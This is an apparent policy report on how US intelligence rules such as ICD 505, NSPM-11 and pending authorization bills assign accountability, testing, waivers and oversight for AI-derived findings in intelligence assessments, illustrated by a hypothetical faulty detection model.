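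Analysts relying on their judgment believed Curveball, so a firm default would be better than judgment alone for a small class of findings. When a main judgment depends on an AI-derived finding, the analyst should need at least one other piece of evidence whose likely errors have a different cause, and she should record why she thinks the causes differ. An agent's report or a set of purchase records would qualify, but a second model's analysis of the same photograph normally would not. For routine counts and translations, testing the system and checking samples would be enough.

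If she cannot find such evidence, she should still be free to report the finding at its proper weight:

> A detection model flagged the site as a possible biological weapons facility. On this evidence alone, it is very unlikely to be one. No other reporting supports the flag, and the building may be a vaccine plant. A new photograph or records of equipment purchases could change this judgment.

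## Accountability, exceptions and enforcement

If a carefully sourced assessment is wrong because of an AI system's mistake, American rules hold intelligence staff accountable for the analysis and agency heads accountable for civil liberties and privacy. The rules are much less clear about who is accountable for the AI system itself.

### What analysts and agency heads answer for

Clause D.6.a of ODNI's ICD 505 makes intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI. If an analyst writes that three uranium hexafluoride cylinders stood at a plant's loading dock, and they turn out to be propane tanks, she cannot excuse the error by saying that a detection model supplied the count.

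"Personnel" also covers the imagery analyst who agreed with the count and the manager who released the paper. ODNI did not divide the responsibility among them or attach a penalty. Read literally, "outcomes" is also broad enough to make an analyst answer for an air strike that a president ordered because of her paper. It is more sensible to hold each person responsible for the results of their own work.

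Agency heads have a different duty under section 2(d) of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable for meeting that paragraph's obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. A wrong cylinder count at a foreign plant does not breach these obligations, but an agency head would be accountable if the agency unlawfully used the same model to watch Americans' homes, however accurate its counts were.

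One mistake can involve both duties. If a clustering model wrongly places an American trader in a nuclear procurement network, the analyst answers for the bad judgment and the agency head for any breach of the trader's privacy. The trader could not sue under the memorandum, because section 7(c) rules out any right enforceable in court.

Neither provision clearly covers the engineer who built the model or the official who approved it. The 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* required agencies to have ways of holding developers, operators and users accountable for their contributions, until Trump rescinded it. D.4.b of ICD 505 is vaguer, requiring each agency to have a process for "identifying accountability" for inaccurate outputs. An agency could use that process to blame either a skipped test or the analyst.

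### The checks inside the agencies

ICD 505 contains several checks that could catch a faulty model before or after it affects an assessment.

| Check | Agency's duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reports (D.4.b) | Tell users how to give feedback, and respond when a model performs outside expectations | No express duty to warn readers of earlier assessments |
| Audits (D.4.c) | Audit its AI periodically and let staff review the results | No fixed interval and no outside auditor |
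| Model registry (D.4.d) | Record each model in a central inventory | Duty begins only once the community's chief AI officer designates a registry |
| Performance tests (D.5.e) | Test for unexpected changes | Agency chooses the interval |
| Change notices (D.5.f) | Give the community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency or degrade an assigned function | No direct notice to analysts |
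| Agency AI officers (D.2.c) | Appoint a senior official to oversee AI | The same official promotes adoption |

An analyst with the right to review audit results could ask for the detection model's latest audit before relying on it, and find out whether the model has trouble with propane tanks. But she has to know the audit exists and have time to read it, and a six-month-old result may describe an earlier version of the model.

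Each agency's AI officer coordinates the buying, staffing and funding needed to adopt AI, and also receives reports of its misuse. These jobs can conflict, because an officer whose superiors want faster adoption may be slow to withdraw a popular tool. ODNI reduced this risk by also sending misuse reports to oversight offices and allowing anonymous complaints when appropriate.

### Which checks are known to operate

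There is little public evidence that these checks work. Haines appointed a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, but it was unclear in July 2026 whether anyone still held the job, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). A vacancy would weaken much of the system, because that officer is supposed to designate the registry, maintain the common risk framework, and receive change notices and waiver reports.

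Federal News Network also reports that the position does not exist in statute, which is nearly right. Section 6702, the AI policy statute that Haines cited as authority for ICD 505, mentions the officer but does not create the post. As reproduced by congress.wiki, it directs the officer, "or any officer designated by the Director", to set testing standards for common uses such as machine translation and object detection. A vacancy therefore need not stop work on those standards.

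The directive requires agencies to audit, test and register their models, but it does not show that they do. ODNI may have designated a registry, and agencies may have completed audits, without announcing either. Publishing the number of registered models and completed audits would reveal very little about any secret capability, and would at least show whether agencies carry out the checks.

### Tools outside the directive

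The directive's three exclusions cover vendor trials, some departmental tools and free public AI. Only the exclusion for free public AI is likely to matter once AI output reaches a finished assessment.

If an analyst tests a new detector on the photograph of the plant and then puts its count in her assessment, she has used the detector in operations, and the exclusion for trials no longer applies. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who uses a Pentagon chatbot to draft an assessment is using it for intelligence, so the departmental exclusion does not cover the chatbot.

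Nearly all of ICD 505, by contrast, does not apply to a free translation site, even when an analyst uses it for an assessment. D.6.a does not cover the translation, and the directive does not require her agency to audit the site or collect reports of its faults. The analyst is still responsible for the accuracy of her paper under the ordinary analytic standards.

Congress told the Director to apply AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to public models that agencies host in classified environments, which suggests that this exclusion does not cover them. An agency might still argue that the exclusion covers a free model that it downloads and runs unmodified on its own secret network, because it obtained access on the same terms as the public. ODNI could close this gap by stating that the exclusion ends when an agency hosts the model itself.

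### Waivers

An agency may also leave a tool subject to the directive but waive some of the minimum risk practices. The 2024 framework allowed waivers too, but on stricter terms.

| Term | 2024 framework (rescinded) | ICD 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants a waiver | Chief AI officer, who could not delegate the power | Agency head; no express ban on delegation |
| Grounds | Written finding based on the risks of the particular system | None stated |
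| Duration | Up to one year, renewable | None stated |
| Report within three days | To the department head and the president's national security adviser | To the community's chief AI officer, who shares it with ODNI's privacy officer |
| Public information | Yearly count of all waivers and those still active | None required |

Under the framework, the officer could waive a practice only after finding that following it would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The last ground gave agencies some discretion, but they still had to explain in writing why it applied. The officer also had to reconsider a waiver if the conditions of use changed significantly.

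While ICD 505 and the 2024 rules were both in force, intelligence agencies probably had to meet the terms of both, because ICD 505 built the 2024 rules into its own risk framework. The shorter ICD 505 terms may now be the only ones in force. The three-day ODNI deadline ensures that someone learns of a waiver quickly, provided the chief AI officer's post is filled, but it does not require a good reason for granting one.

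Waivers can be justified, for example when analysts in a crisis need a new translation model before engineers can finish a month of tests. But an agency can waive only the minimum risk practices, and D.6.a is not one of them, so the agency could waive a test of the detection model while the analyst remained fully accountable for the count. ICD 505 does not expressly require anyone to tell her about the waiver. If she knew, she could state in the assessment that the model was untested and lower her confidence.

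### Reviewers outside the production line

The 2004 reform act requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign a person or office to check analytic integrity. That reviewer regularly examines finished products in detail but may not take part in producing them. The reviewer checks, among other things, whether a paper describes its sources properly, expresses uncertainty, separates information from judgment and considers alternatives. All of these checks apply to AI-derived findings.

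Such a reviewer can notice that an assessment omits how the cylinders were counted. But a paper with correct endnotes and careful wording may pass review even if the model it relies on has a serious fault. To find the fault, the reviewer would also need the model's version number and test results.

Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, can investigate how an agency runs its systems. They could check how many models an agency has registered, how often it audits them and which waivers are active, without having to decide whether an intelligence judgment is correct, such as whether a particular plant enriches uranium. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, could ask similar questions. Whether either has already reviewed AI in finished analysis still needs checking, and the results could be classified.

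The House bill for fiscal 2027 would give the intelligence community's inspector general the same law enforcement powers as other cabinet-level inspectors general. Federal News Network reports that Christopher Fox, who holds the post, supports the change and argues that not having these powers has inhibited oversight. The powers could help him if officials concealed evidence of misconduct, but they would be less useful for discovering that an honest agency had used a badly tested detector, because he would need engineers and access to the model for that.

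### What Congress has passed and proposed

The two congressional intelligence committees oversee the agencies, mostly in secret, and write an annual authorization act. The most recent one to become law is part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). One provision requires agencies to track the performance of AI systems and promotes sharing the systems between agencies, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. AGORA's editors had not yet validated the summary. The provision gives performance monitoring some support in statute, whatever happens to ICD 505.

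The bills for fiscal 2027 go further. The House Intelligence Committee approved its version on 20 July 2026 (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). That version would make the intelligence community's chief AI officer a statutory post, so a vacancy should be harder to overlook.

The Senate bill has more to do with finished analysis. Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would write analytic standards into law. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes this as codifying ICD 203, but the bill is stricter. It uses "shall" to require analysts to describe the methods behind a judgment, which ICD 203 only recommends. Section 603 does not mention AI, but a detection model that supplied the cylinder count would probably be part of the method.

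The bill would also require most assessments to include a section explaining their tradecraft, but it exempts papers of fewer than 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief. The president would therefore be less likely than other readers to see how analysts reached a judgment, although the other standards would still apply to the Brief.

Section 603 also requires agencies to measure how well they follow the standards and to use the results in evaluating individual staff. This could strengthen accountability more than D.6.a, which is worded in general terms. But if managers only check that each paper has a tradecraft section, analysts will learn to write good tradecraft sections whether or not they follow the standards. A fair measure would give an analyst credit for finding and reporting that a model was wrong.

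Senators also want better labels for AI used in targeting. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, says his amendment would ensure that all AI outputs are clearly marked. Section 706 is narrower, covering intelligence that someone could reasonably judge useful for targeting with lethal effects. Its labels would identify the model, the task it performed and a person who can answer questions about it. They would have to stay visible as the material passed between users.

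This kind of label would be valuable on any assessment that depends on AI. The named contact matters most for accountability, because the analyst could ask that person whether the model had changed since its last test. For other intelligence, section 703 requires only a study of whether agencies should identify material that AI generated or materially modified. ICD 505 already requires agencies to notify recipients in many such cases. The senators may want to examine how to preserve that notice, or they may doubt that agencies apply the rule consistently.

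Some of the proposed checks would still miss ordinary mistakes. Section 703 would create a system for tracking incidents that compromise an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as a foreign hacker altering the detection model. The tracking system probably would not cover an error like mistaking propane tanks for uranium cylinders because the model's training data included too few propane tanks.

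Section 705 would give Congress earlier warning of new AI uses. Every six months, the Director would report on the uses that agencies were considering for the following year, including their risks and any unfinished tests. The reports would be classified, but the committees could question a plan for AI-only assessments before agencies released any. The Senate committee approved the bill 14 to 3 on 20 May. This report treats the provisions as proposals because any progress since the committee's August report still needs checking.

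### When the model changes without warning

Suppose the agency tests its detection model in March and finds that 90 percent of its marks are correct. In April the vendor updates the model to a version that is worse at telling uranium hexafluoride cylinders from propane tanks, and only 60 percent of its marks are correct. The analyst's screen still shows the same model name.

In May the model marks three cylinders at the plant. An imagery analyst examines the photograph without the model's labels before seeing them, and cautiously agrees. The all-source analyst names the model in her assessment, gives its March test result and finds an agent's report that pressurised cylinders were delivered. She considers whether the plant processes copper, then judges that it is likely to enrich uranium. In August the agency learns that the cylinders contained propane and that the plant does process copper.

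She is responsible for the assessment under D.6.a, even though she followed every rule. At a minimum, she should explain what happened and help correct the paper. Disciplining her would be much harder to justify, because the March result was the latest she had and she could not have known about the update.

Her agency may also have complied with ICD 505, the ODNI directive, which lets it choose any interval between performance tests that maintains the necessary performance. If it tests every 90 days and the update arrives at a random point between tests, the changed model runs for an average of 45 days before the next test. At 200 findings a week, analysts would receive an average of almost 1,300 findings from it before that test.

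The rule on change notices offers little protection in this case. An agency cannot report an update it does not know about, and it must report a known update to the intelligence community's chief AI officer only if the change could significantly disrupt another agency or degrade an assigned function. That officer might pass the notice to agency AI officers, but nobody has an express duty to pass it to the analyst.

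NSPM-11 deals more directly with the vendor, because section 2(c) requires agencies to guard against material changes that the government has not approved. If the vendor could make this update secretly, the agency had not secured the required protection. The vendor might also have broken its contract. Under section 3(b), companies can lose their contracts, but only for a repeated pattern of conduct, so one bad update would probably not be enough.

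But the agency's engineers might have approved this update, or automatic updates when they bought the system, without the analyst knowing. The government would then have known about and approved the change, as section 2(c) requires, but her assessment would still have been wrong.

The statute partly addresses this problem by requiring the Director's policies to include conditions for monitoring and retraining models, and minimum guidelines for tracking what else a retrained model affects. If an agency included finished assessments in that tracking, it could list every paper that used the April version and warn the readers. ICD 505 does not expressly require agencies to do this, so a minister or president might never learn that an older paper relied on the same faulty model.

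A simple nightly test would have caught the change. The agency could have run the model on a fixed set of photographs for which the March version had made 200 marks, 180 of them correct. If the new version had also made 200 marks but only 120 were correct, chance could hardly have explained the drop. The agency could then have stopped using the model and contacted the analyst before she finished her paper. It would have had to withhold the photographs from the vendor so that the vendor could not train the model on them.

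### Whether the analyst's responsibility is fair

People normally deserve blame for a mistake if they could have known about the danger and done something about it. The analyst in this case could do neither. She cannot inspect the model and may not have the training to understand it if she could. Blaming her also gives the vendor and the agency less reason to prevent the next silent update, though they could do so more easily than she could.

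D.6.a could go unenforced as well as being unfair. If managers accept that an analyst could not have found a model's fault, they will not punish her. If they do punish her, other analysts may stop using good tools or hide their mistakes, even though the system for reporting faults depends on their willingness to admit that a model misled them.

A defender of the rule could argue that analysts have always answered for judgments based on things they cannot inspect. An analyst doesn't meet the agent who reports from inside the plant, but she still has to ask how he knows, compare his report with others and warn readers if his record is poor. If she could blame every AI-derived error on the model, she would have less reason to open the photograph, and a busy manager would have less reason to give her time to do it. Readers also need a person they can question, since a model can't take responsibility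 for correcting the paper.

The comparison between a model and an agent is a good one, but it also means the agency owes the analyst similar information about both. When she uses an agent's report, the agency normally describes his access and past reliability. For a model, she needs the equivalent, including its current version, the date and results of its last test, its known faults and any waivers. The British CETaS study likewise left the evaluation of error rates to the organisation that writes the assessment, not to each analyst alone.

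D.6.a is fair if "accountable" means that the analyst must explain and correct every AI-derived finding she uses, but deserves blame only for what she could reasonably have checked. She would then be at fault if she copied the cylinder count without opening the photograph, or ignored a warning that the model had changed. If no warning was sent, the agency would be at fault. ODNI's text allows this reading but does not require it, so agencies should write it into the accountability process they must already have under D.4.b.
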